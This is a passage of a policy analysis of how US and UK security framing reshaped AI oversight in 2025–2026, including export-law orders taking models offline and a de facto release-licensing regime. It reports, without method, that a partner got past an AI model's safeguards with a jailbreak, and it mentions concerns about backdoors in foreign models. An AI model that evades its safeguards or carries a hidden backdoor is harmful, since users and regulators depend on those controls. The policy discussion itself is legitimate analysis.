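The US AI Safety Institute also survived. On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and remain part of NIST. CAISI would be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government", almost exactly the role Biden had given the institute. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations.

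The subjects of those evaluations changed more. Biden had also wanted tests for risks to privacy, free expression and civil rights, and for models' ability to act autonomously. Lutnick asked CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He added the study of foreign models, including possible hidden backdoors, and told CAISI to resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments.

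Commentators disagreed about how much it mattered that the US AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented it as the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, argued that the government was turning from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Both descriptions are fair, since CAISI kept its testing role but got different priorities. The change gave the Pentagon and the NSA no authority over AI companies.

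The administration's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers. It also describes the decision whether and how to release a model as "fundamentally up to the developer". Lazzarotti pointed out in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* that the plan created no new laws or regulatory mandates. Bullock (2025) welcomed the evaluations in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* but noted that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

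### How much was secret

Biden's memorandum came with a classified annex on sensitive matters such as adversaries' use of AI. The AI Safety Institute had to report its findings to the president, through the national security adviser, at least once a year. Biden did not ask the institute to publish the report or send it to Congress. The memorandum's public text did list which agency would test for which danger, and by what date.

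The Action Plan recommended more classified computing and new data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. These were for the military and intelligence agencies' own data, so they did not limit what developers could publish.

Secrecy is the hardest of the four signs to detect, because the public record looks normal when a secret is well kept. In March 2025 Leicht looked for indirect traces. A hidden military programme to build advanced AI would need leading researchers and an enormous number of chips, and he saw no indication that the Pentagon had acquired either. He also saw no strong push to adapt the military's command structure to AI. This is good evidence against a large secret project, but it could not rule out something small, such as a classified testing team.

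### Where the money went

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to help the armed forces use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, according to CDAO (2025). Together the four were worth at most $800 million, which is less than the Pentagon spends on an average day.

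The office called this a "commercial-first approach". It was buying help from companies that already had a thriving civilian market, and it got no say over what they trained next. Leicht had described earlier AI contracts as a tiny part of the defence budget, similar in size to the Pentagon's other experiments with niche technologies. The July contracts were more prominent but still fitted that description.

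The privately funded $500 billion Stargate plan was over 600 times the combined ceiling of the four contracts. Trump had presented it in mostly civilian terms, though, as Leicht noted, OpenAI promoted its possible geopolitical benefits.

Spending is a poor measure of how much the armed forces depend on a supplier, though. The Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic, for example, had little to do with the size of the contract.

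The Genesis Mission is harder to classify. Trump launched it on 24 November 2025. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) presents it as a way to double the productivity of American science. The department had 120 days to choose the first datasets and AI models, and to plan how to add data from universities, other agencies and approved companies. It had 240 days to review laboratories where AI could direct robots in experiments, according to the text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025).

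Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025) says the order "further tightens links between science and security". That is plausible, because the Energy Department both funds civilian science and builds nuclear weapons, and it could use a large collection of scientific data for either. A future government AI project could use the data too. But companies would join as partners, and the mission gave officials no control over commercial models.

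### What the language justified

Security language was common under both Biden and Trump. Lael Brainard, Biden's national economic adviser, said that keeping the lead in advanced models would be "vital for our national security" (Brainard 2024, *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*). An economic official might once have talked about growth instead. An expert interviewed by FedScoop thought the definition of national security had changed over the previous decade, and that the National Security Memorandum reflected this by covering the National Science Foundation as well as the Pentagon. If the term now covers basic research, an official who uses it may not be asking for emergency powers.

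Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, often warned in public about the dangers of increasingly capable AI. According to Leicht, though, he was careful not to suggest that the government should run its development.

Three days into his term, Trump made "global AI dominance" official policy in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He asked his national security adviser to write the Action Plan with his science adviser and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The plan opens by describing a race for dominance whose winner will "reap broad economic and military benefits", according to the excerpt in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) also opens by describing a race.

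But the administration mainly used the race as a reason to deregulate. The Action Plan's first recommendations were to repeal federal rules that hindered AI and to consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome rules. Lutnick accused his predecessors of much the same thing Wæver had warned about, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

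*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules because they believe speed will make them more secure. In 2025, for example, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters said the United States would lose to China without it. Abiri thinks the sacrifice is a bad trade because any lead is short-lived. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

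In 2025, alarm about national security helped to remove civilian AI rules, and security agencies did not take over the work. This fits poorly with the lesser-evil argument, whose advocates tend to assume that such alarm will lead to state control unless civilian rules come first.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, see power moving towards the AI industry instead. When the United States developed nuclear power, elected representatives and regulators helped decide how much risk the public should accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations now make that judgement for military AI, and use talk of an arms race to justify lower standards. Decisions can therefore leave civilian public bodies without going to the security agencies. But developers do not always want lower standards than the military does. Anthropic,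 for example, later refused to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons.

### Britain's new name

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He made the announcement at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign-policy officials. Ten days later he told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025).

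The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes the institute's new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. eWeek reports that the government also dropped two subjects, saying the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Four months later, CAISI's new remit left out similar subjects.

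The institute also announced closer links with defence and intelligence bodies. According to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*, it would assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. Other partners included the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ.

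Ministers and the institute's leaders played down the change. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Kyle said, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," but also promised a "renewed focus". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start, and welcomed a "deepening partnership with the national security community" (Sims). But the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security.

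The AI Now Institute may have been right about the government's wider interests, but the partnership's stated purpose was to assess risks, and that alone would not give the Ministry of Defence any control over models. Much of the new work was also ordinary policing of crimes such as fraud and abuse images, which governments deal with through criminal law and don't need emergency powers to address. Kyle explained the change to a parliamentary committee, and the government made a written statement about it to both Houses, as it would for most policies. The AI Security Institute was still a civilian body without power over model releases, though it says the government has since moved it to the Cabinet Office.

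A few weeks later, Leicht jokingly cited the renaming as an example of how predicting security control can help bring it about. If he was right, a new name can attract different staff and partners and make a later transfer of power seem natural, though the transfer would still be a separate decision.

### The position at the end of 2025

| Event | New label or priority | Change in power |
|---|---|---|
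| US memorandum, October 2024 | AI leadership as a national-security goal | The civilian institute leads voluntary tests, and the NSA gets a classified testing role |
| TRAINS taskforce, November 2024 | Joint work on national-security risks | Security agencies join the tests but gain no authority over companies |
| Revocation of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | "Dominance" as the aim of policy | The government loses a reporting duty |
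| UK renaming, February 2025 | "Security" replaces "Safety"; crime in, bias out | None |
| US renaming, June 2025 | "Safety" goes; foreign models in, civil rights out | None |
| Pentagon contracts, July 2025 | Frontier AI as a military tool | The Pentagon gains some influence as a customer |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Deregulation as the way to win a race | None at once |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | AI for science as part of a race | The Energy Department gets to combine data |

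By the end of 2025, one could fairly say that security had become a standard reason for AI policy in both countries, and that the two testing institutes had changed their priorities to match. But security officials were not taking control of frontier AI. Companies still chose whether to submit a model for testing and when to release it. On this evidence, the 20 per cent chance of government control that Metaculus users had given in October looks reasonable.

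The clearest preparation for an emergency was the Action Plan's recommendation that the Pentagon sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power. In a crisis, the armed forces could then have competed with OpenAI and Anthropic for the same rented machines. However, the agreements would be negotiated and would apply only in national emergencies.

Some evidence from the year also counts against the lesser-evil argument's second premise, that governments will take control of AI once they see what is at stake. Officials repeatedly said that AI could decide the balance of power, but they still left the technology to the market. A defender of the premise could reply that officials had not yet seen a model frightening enough to make them act.

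The four signs also miss powers that officials already hold but have not used, because they measure only what officials are doing. Export law, for example, was available throughout 2025, and the government used it against Anthropic the following June.

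## How the United States came to approve model releases in 2026

At the end of 2025, American developers decided for themselves when to release a model. By early July 2026, OpenAI was waiting for the Trump administration's permission to launch GPT-5.6 to the public. Congress had passed no licensing law in that time. The administration came to approve releases over about three months, through a letter to one company and an executive order that did not authorize licensing.

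### Mythos and the shelved order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, those still unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, responded by calling financial executives to an urgent meeting. Anthropic gave the model only to chosen partners, and OpenAI soon did the same with GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities.

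Federal agencies also wanted access to Mythos, even though Trump had ordered them in February to stop using Anthropic's products. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House was looking for a way around its own ban. One of its sources said officials had started work on an AI order before Mythos appeared, so the model may have made the order more urgent without being the only reason for it.

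In early May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. Most of the leading American developers were therefore part of a voluntary civilian testing scheme before the White House tried anything stronger.

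Officials disagreed about what to do next. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested safety reviews like those of the Food and Drug Administration, and his colleagues had to retract the idea (Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). A draft order asked developers to give the government their models 90 days before release. The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May with the heads of leading technology companies but cancelled it at the last minute. According to CSIS, Trump and his senior advisers had doubts, and technology executives opposed the order.

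### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a softer version on 2 June. The main change was to cut the 90 days to 30. The White House gave the agencies 60 days to set up the NSA's classified benchmark and design the voluntary framework for examining "covered frontier models". The 30 days end when a developer first shares a model with "other trusted partners", so officials, who also help choose those partners, may see the model well before the public launch.

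Under one clause, nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only what agencies can do under that section of the order, though many readers took it as a promise that there would be no licensing. A later clause preserves every power agencies already had under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still use export law, and it did so ten days later.

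Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued when Trump signed the order that it really set up involuntary licensing, as he recalls in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He was closer to what happened than CSIS, which had concluded that the order would probably change little about how developers dealt with the government. CSIS read the text fairly but treated the order as the most the administration was willing to do.

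### How export law took two models offline

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often does this by publishing rules, but it can move faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without prior public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain buyers in China.

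On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5, its new public model, or Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. The letter relied partly on the "deemed exports" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. It therefore covered a French engineer on a work visa in California as well as a customer in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who might have been helping to fix the problem.

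The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, and the law officials relied on gives them no power over sales to Americans. But within hours Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality and had no other sure way to obey.

At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler confirmed the letter had not gone through an interagency review and said none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. When a representative asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was the job of CAISI, the department's civilian testing centre.

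### Whether using a model is an export

Fable 5 users send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back, but the model's weights stay on the servers. Lawyers therefore disagree about what Anthropic was exporting, and Rozenshtein sets out the possibilities.

| What officials might be controlling | Who would need a licence to receive it | How well it fits export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them, but not ordinary users | Well |
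| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who get help with a cyberattack | Arguably, if an answer counts as information needed to make or use a controlled hacking tool |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poorly |

The letter depended on the last and weakest of these theories. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that these opinions were still on the BIS website. In January the House had also passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, presumably because its members thought BIS did not already have this power.

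Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, which is that foreign users might copy much of a model's ability through distillation. This means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But ordinary software carries a similar risk, because engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. Under the export rules, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is still not a deemed export. It is hard to see why the risk of distillation should make access to a model an export.

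The department's stated grounds did not match the order's scope either. One ground was a regulation against military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for restricting all foreigners on that basis.

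The other ground was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process they believed that section required (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's answer in July may be right about "is informed" letters in general, but it does not settle what the Act requires for emerging technology.

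The order was therefore open to challenge, but Lutnick lifted it a week after a lawsuit by Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada. Officials can use even a doubtful legal theory to keep a model offline for as long as they need to negotiate with its developer.

### Two accounts of the June order

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. He said the government issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

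Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about them before the release and that they were common to other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that is right, the government at best overreacted and at worst was punishing a company it disliked. The order covered only Anthropic, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable skills. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting the company in court, welcomed the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

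Both sides agree that someone got past the safeguards. They disagree about how much this would have helped an attacker who could already use other models. Running the same test on several models would do much to settle that question, and the four House members asked Lutnick for that comparison. At the hearing, Kessler would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risk itself.

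Later events make it less likely that the administration acted only out of a grudge against Anthropic. Within two weeks it also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, although OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon. But it made that request before OpenAI's launch, whereas it sent Anthropic an order late on a Friday, after the launch. Hostility to Anthropic may explain the harsher treatment better than it explains the decision to intervene.

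### GPT-5.6 and the return of Fable

OpenAI had been discussing its next model with the administration since before the order against Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration's request to limit the launch became public on 25 June. Sam Altman told his staff that he had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. The next day OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. In his public announcement, Altman called the limited launch "bad news".

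Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter on 26 June. It let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had the stronger hacking skills, but it came back first because Anthropic could limit it to organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 was for everyone.

By then, some of Trump's allies in the technology industry were unhappy. Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but he now warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

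On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Another developer could not learn much from these terms about how safe a model has to be, because they do not specify how much danger is too much.

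The administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. By then, Constantin (2026) had reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

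In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

### The August framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not publish it. The executive order makes the cyber benchmark secret but does not classify the framework, which many observers had expected to read. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all commented on a draft.

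On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Axios described its contents in *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), based on accounts from people briefed on those meetings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national-security risk, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration review the models, so no single office is responsible for the result. They asked companies to send models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

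The framework does more to protect the models during review. Officials must keep them in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and log all access. These rules address a real danger. The Congressional Research Service had warned that gathering sensitive details about frontier models in federal systems would make those systems a target.

Open-weight models are exempt from review. They are less capable than the best American closed models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026). The exemption spares their developers a review, but it also means that Chinese open models are not reviewed. A source told Axios that the system works because companies want to be in the government's "good graces", but that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

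Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules" (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The argument for hiding the benchmark from attackers does not justify withholding a definition of "covered model" or the rules for choosing trusted partners. No one outside the meetings could tell whether foreign governments qualified as partners.

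### From September to December

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after delaying the launch for more safety testing. It was the first model the company rated "critical" for cyber skills under its own safety framework, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI gave Astra first to selected organisations and planned to open it to paying customers within days, but kept the strongest cyber features for a few trusted testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

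GPT-6 Astra's launch looked much like GPT-5.6's, but OpenAI presented the limits as its own decision. OpenAI may have learned what officials would accept, or it may have thought the precautions necessary anyway, as Anthropic had when it restricted Mythos in April. Because the framework is secret, the public cannot easily tell which releases officials have influenced. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos the day Astra came out.

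In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, according to Stan. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators had asked how much the industry had influenced the framework. A week later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things that outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. On 30 October, the White House refused Protect Democracy's request for the records.

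By the end of the year the government was trying to influence what companies researched as well as when they released finished models. It asked them to pause their work on breaking encryption.

### Licensing without standards

Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the liberal Center for American Progress, that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps add up to one. Ball, who had worked in the Trump administration, reached the same view. His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Transformer had made much the same complaint about the order against Anthropic.

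Under de facto licensing, companies wait for approval that no law requires. The main releases of 2026 fit this description to different degrees.

| Model | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Access for chosen partners only | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Both offline, then Mythos back for approved partners, then both restored | The Commerce Department, by order |
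| GPT-5.6, June and July | Limited preview, then a broad launch | The administration, by request |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber, July | Early access for the government | Google, as far as is publicly known |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Staged launch | OpenAI, as far as is publicly known |

The case for calling the system licensing is very strong for June and July. OpenAI had a model ready, wanted to launch it openly and waited until officials agreed. The evidence is weaker for later releases, because a company can show officials a model without needing their permission to release it. But Kessler's threat still stands, and a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic may comply without being ordered to. The system also applies only to leading closed models, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the government now licenses AI in general.

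Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to a president having this power without rules. He imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee, or delaying one company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no evidence that either has happened. He argues that either could happen in secret, and that the losing side would have no published standard to cite against the decision.

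Anthropic took a similar position on the day of the order, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Conner also wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and court review. Both accept that the government should have the power to stop a release, but object to how it used that power.

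### Whether this supports the lesser-evil argument

Supporters of the argument can cite 2026 as good evidence that governments will take some control once AI frightens them. The administration had spent its first year removing AI rules, yet it was approving releases within weeks of an order that authorized no licensing. In the earlier model, this is a reason to raise p<sub>0</sub>, the chance of a takeover without regulation, at least if control over releases counts as a takeover.

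The choice of tool also fits the argument. No statute set out how to stop a dangerous release, so officials used an export law that affected Americans only by accident. Just Security similarly argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but private letters to individual companies. However, Kessler told the House hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He seemed content with the tools he had, so the lack of a statute may not have been what held him back.

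The export order lasted eighteen days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public two weeks after its preview. Critics can point out that many ordinary regulators take longer to approve a product. But the government kept the review process and the threat behind it after it lifted the controls, so the order's length is weak evidence of how long the new relationship will last.

They can also say that civilians were in charge. Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the letter, a civilian bureau enforced it, and the Defense Department did not have to approve it. This is a serious objection to calling what happened in June a military takeover. It is a weaker objection to calling it a security takeover, a broader term that includes executive officials acting on national-security grounds. Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence, and the NSA's director now decides which models the government should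 examine. June is best seen as a borderline case, in which a civilian department used security powers with very little of the openness that supporters of civilian regulation want.

The last objection is that politics drove the order. How much this matters depends on which account of the jailbreak is true. If Sacks is right, officials saw an urgent danger and had no better legal tool. A civilian regulator that could impose a short hold, and then had to justify it to a judge, would have given them most of what they wanted and might have made the export letter unnecessary. If Anthropic is right, officials wanted to hurt a company they disliked. They could have ignored the regulator and sent the same letter, or pressured the regulator to act for them, unless Congress had also limited their use of export law.

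## How existing institutions shape the response to a crisis

The lesser-evil argument depends on the claim that American officials would have behaved differently in June 2026 if a civilian regulator with real powers had already existed. Its supporters reason that officials in a hurry use the laws and agencies they already have because they have no time to design new ones. Three theories from political science and history support this reasoning, but none of them implies that civilian bodies have an advantage over security agencies.

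### Windows, ratchets and early choices

The American political scientist John Kingdon spent years interviewing people who worked on federal health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he explained why governments suddenly act on problems they have long ignored. Specialists in agencies, universities and pressure groups keep working on proposals even when there is no demand for them. An accident or a change of government then opens a "policy window" in which action is possible. People who already have a finished proposal attach it to the new problem, but the window usually closes quickly as attention moves on, so those who start drafting only after it opens tend to miss their chance.

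In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet in government power. In a crisis, the public demands action and the government takes new powers. When the crisis ends, it gives up only some of them, because agencies and their clients defend what they have gained and everyone else has got used to the new powers. In 1917, for example, Congress gave the president power over trade with wartime enemies. Franklin Roosevelt used that law in peacetime, in 1933, to close every American bank. The emergency-powers act that could now stop a developer from moving abroad descends from the same law.

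Path dependence is the idea that early choices become harder to reverse over time. Paul Pierson applied it to politics in a much-cited 2000 article. Founding an institution takes a lot of money and effort, so people prefer to adapt an old one. Staff then learn to run it, and companies and other agencies arrange their work around it, so replacing it becomes less attractive each year. This is part of the reason the rule that nuclear information is born classified has lasted since 1946.

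Together these theories make a decent case for legislating before a crisis, but they apply to every law and agency a government has. Creating a civilian AI regulator gives officials one more option in an emergency, alongside the existing export laws, defence statutes and intelligence agencies. The theories do not predict which option officials will choose.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, lost its cooling water and about half its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but for several days nobody was sure of that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then five years old, handled the start of the crisis badly. Its staff misunderstood a radiation reading and recommended an evacuation. Its chairman reversed the recommendation, but many thousands of people left anyway.

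President Jimmy Carter nevertheless relied on the NRC. He sent one of its senior engineers, Harold Denton, to the site as his personal representative. The commission made the owners of similar reactors shut them down for changes, and stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year. An inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, harshly criticised the NRC and recommended replacing its five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more authority, but he moved responsibility for off-site emergency planning to another civilian body, the new Federal Emergency Management Agency.

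This example best supports the lesser-evil argument. The regulator performed poorly but kept its job, as path dependence would predict. It could also do what the president needed, because it had the legal power to close reactors and engineers who understood them.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) survived the Three Mile Island accident, but nobody was competing with it for control of civilian nuclear power. No enemy had caused the accident, the armed forces had no use for a commercial power station, and the NRC had no part in weapons work. Three Mile Island therefore shows that a civilian regulator can survive a frightening accident, which is much easier than surviving a national-security emergency.

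### After September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a harder test, because the United States already had civilian or judicial bodies overseeing both air travel and surveillance.

The PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Congress could move that fast because the Justice Department had much of the text ready, including powers it had asked for in the 1990s and not received. This fits Kingdon's theory that a crisis lets advocates pass proposals they have already prepared, and in this case the proposals came from a security agency. Congress set sixteen of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006, which fits Higgs's argument that governments keep some of the powers they gain in a crisis. One of the most disputed powers, which let the FBI demand business records, did not lapse until 2020.

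The civilian aviation regulator responded quickly to the September 11 attacks but still lost part of its job. That morning the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered all civil aircraft over the country, about 4,500, to land. Ten weeks later Congress took airport screening away from the airlines and their contractors, whom the FAA had supervised, and gave it to a new Transportation Security Administration. Screening had visibly failed, and the FAA shared the blame. The new agency was also civilian and started out in the FAA's parent department, but it could issue urgent security directives without public comment, and in 2003 it moved to the Department of Homeland Security. Having a regulator in place did not prevent a shift towards security control, though it may have helped keep the military out.

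The PATRIOT Act built on the surveillance court created in 1978, adding four judges and making the court's orders easier to get. But while Congress was still debating those changes, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect Americans' international calls and emails without going to the court. For years, the presiding judge was the only member of the court who knew.

The programme began to come back under the court's oversight before the public knew about it. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers concluded that one part, the bulk collection of internet records, had no adequate legal basis, and the department's leaders prepared to resign. Bush suspended that part, and in July 2004 the court approved a version of it. *The New York Times* revealed the eavesdropping in December 2005. The administration put the rest under court orders in January 2007, and Congress passed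 a permanent scheme in July 2008.

The 2008 law did not restore the 1978 rules. Judges now approve, once a year, the government's general procedures for targeting foreigners abroad, and no longer rule on each target whose messages pass through the United States. The law also gave immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped the NSA. But it required a court order to target Americans overseas, which the 1978 law had not.

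The court did not stop a security takeover of surveillance, but it made a partial reversal easier. The lawyers who objected in 2004 could point to a statute that the programme broke and a court that could approve a lawful version. Without these, they might have had only a general complaint about presidential power. In the earlier model, the court probably did more to reduce L<sub>1</sub>, the harm of a takeover with regulation in place, than p<sub>1</sub>, the chance of one. The partial reversal also took nearly seven years, by which time an AI model would be many generations out of date.

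### CAISI loses its place and gets some of it back

In the spring of 2026, American officials first responded to Claude Mythos Preview by turning to CAISI, much as the theories would predict. CAISI signed up more developers in May. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, its TRAINS taskforce would assess models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release.

That arrangement lasted about a month. The June executive order had the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up the new testing process, and gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role. CISA, a civilian body that protects critical infrastructure, was a natural choice on paper, but the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes it as "in tatters". The administration had cut a third of CISA's staff and forced out nearly all its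 senior career officials, and the agency had no Senate-confirmed leader. The NSA had lost leaders in a political purge but had mostly escaped deep cuts, so the weakened CISA was poorly placed to compete with it for new work.

CAISI was weak for similar reasons. In April the White House removed its new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials behind the June order.

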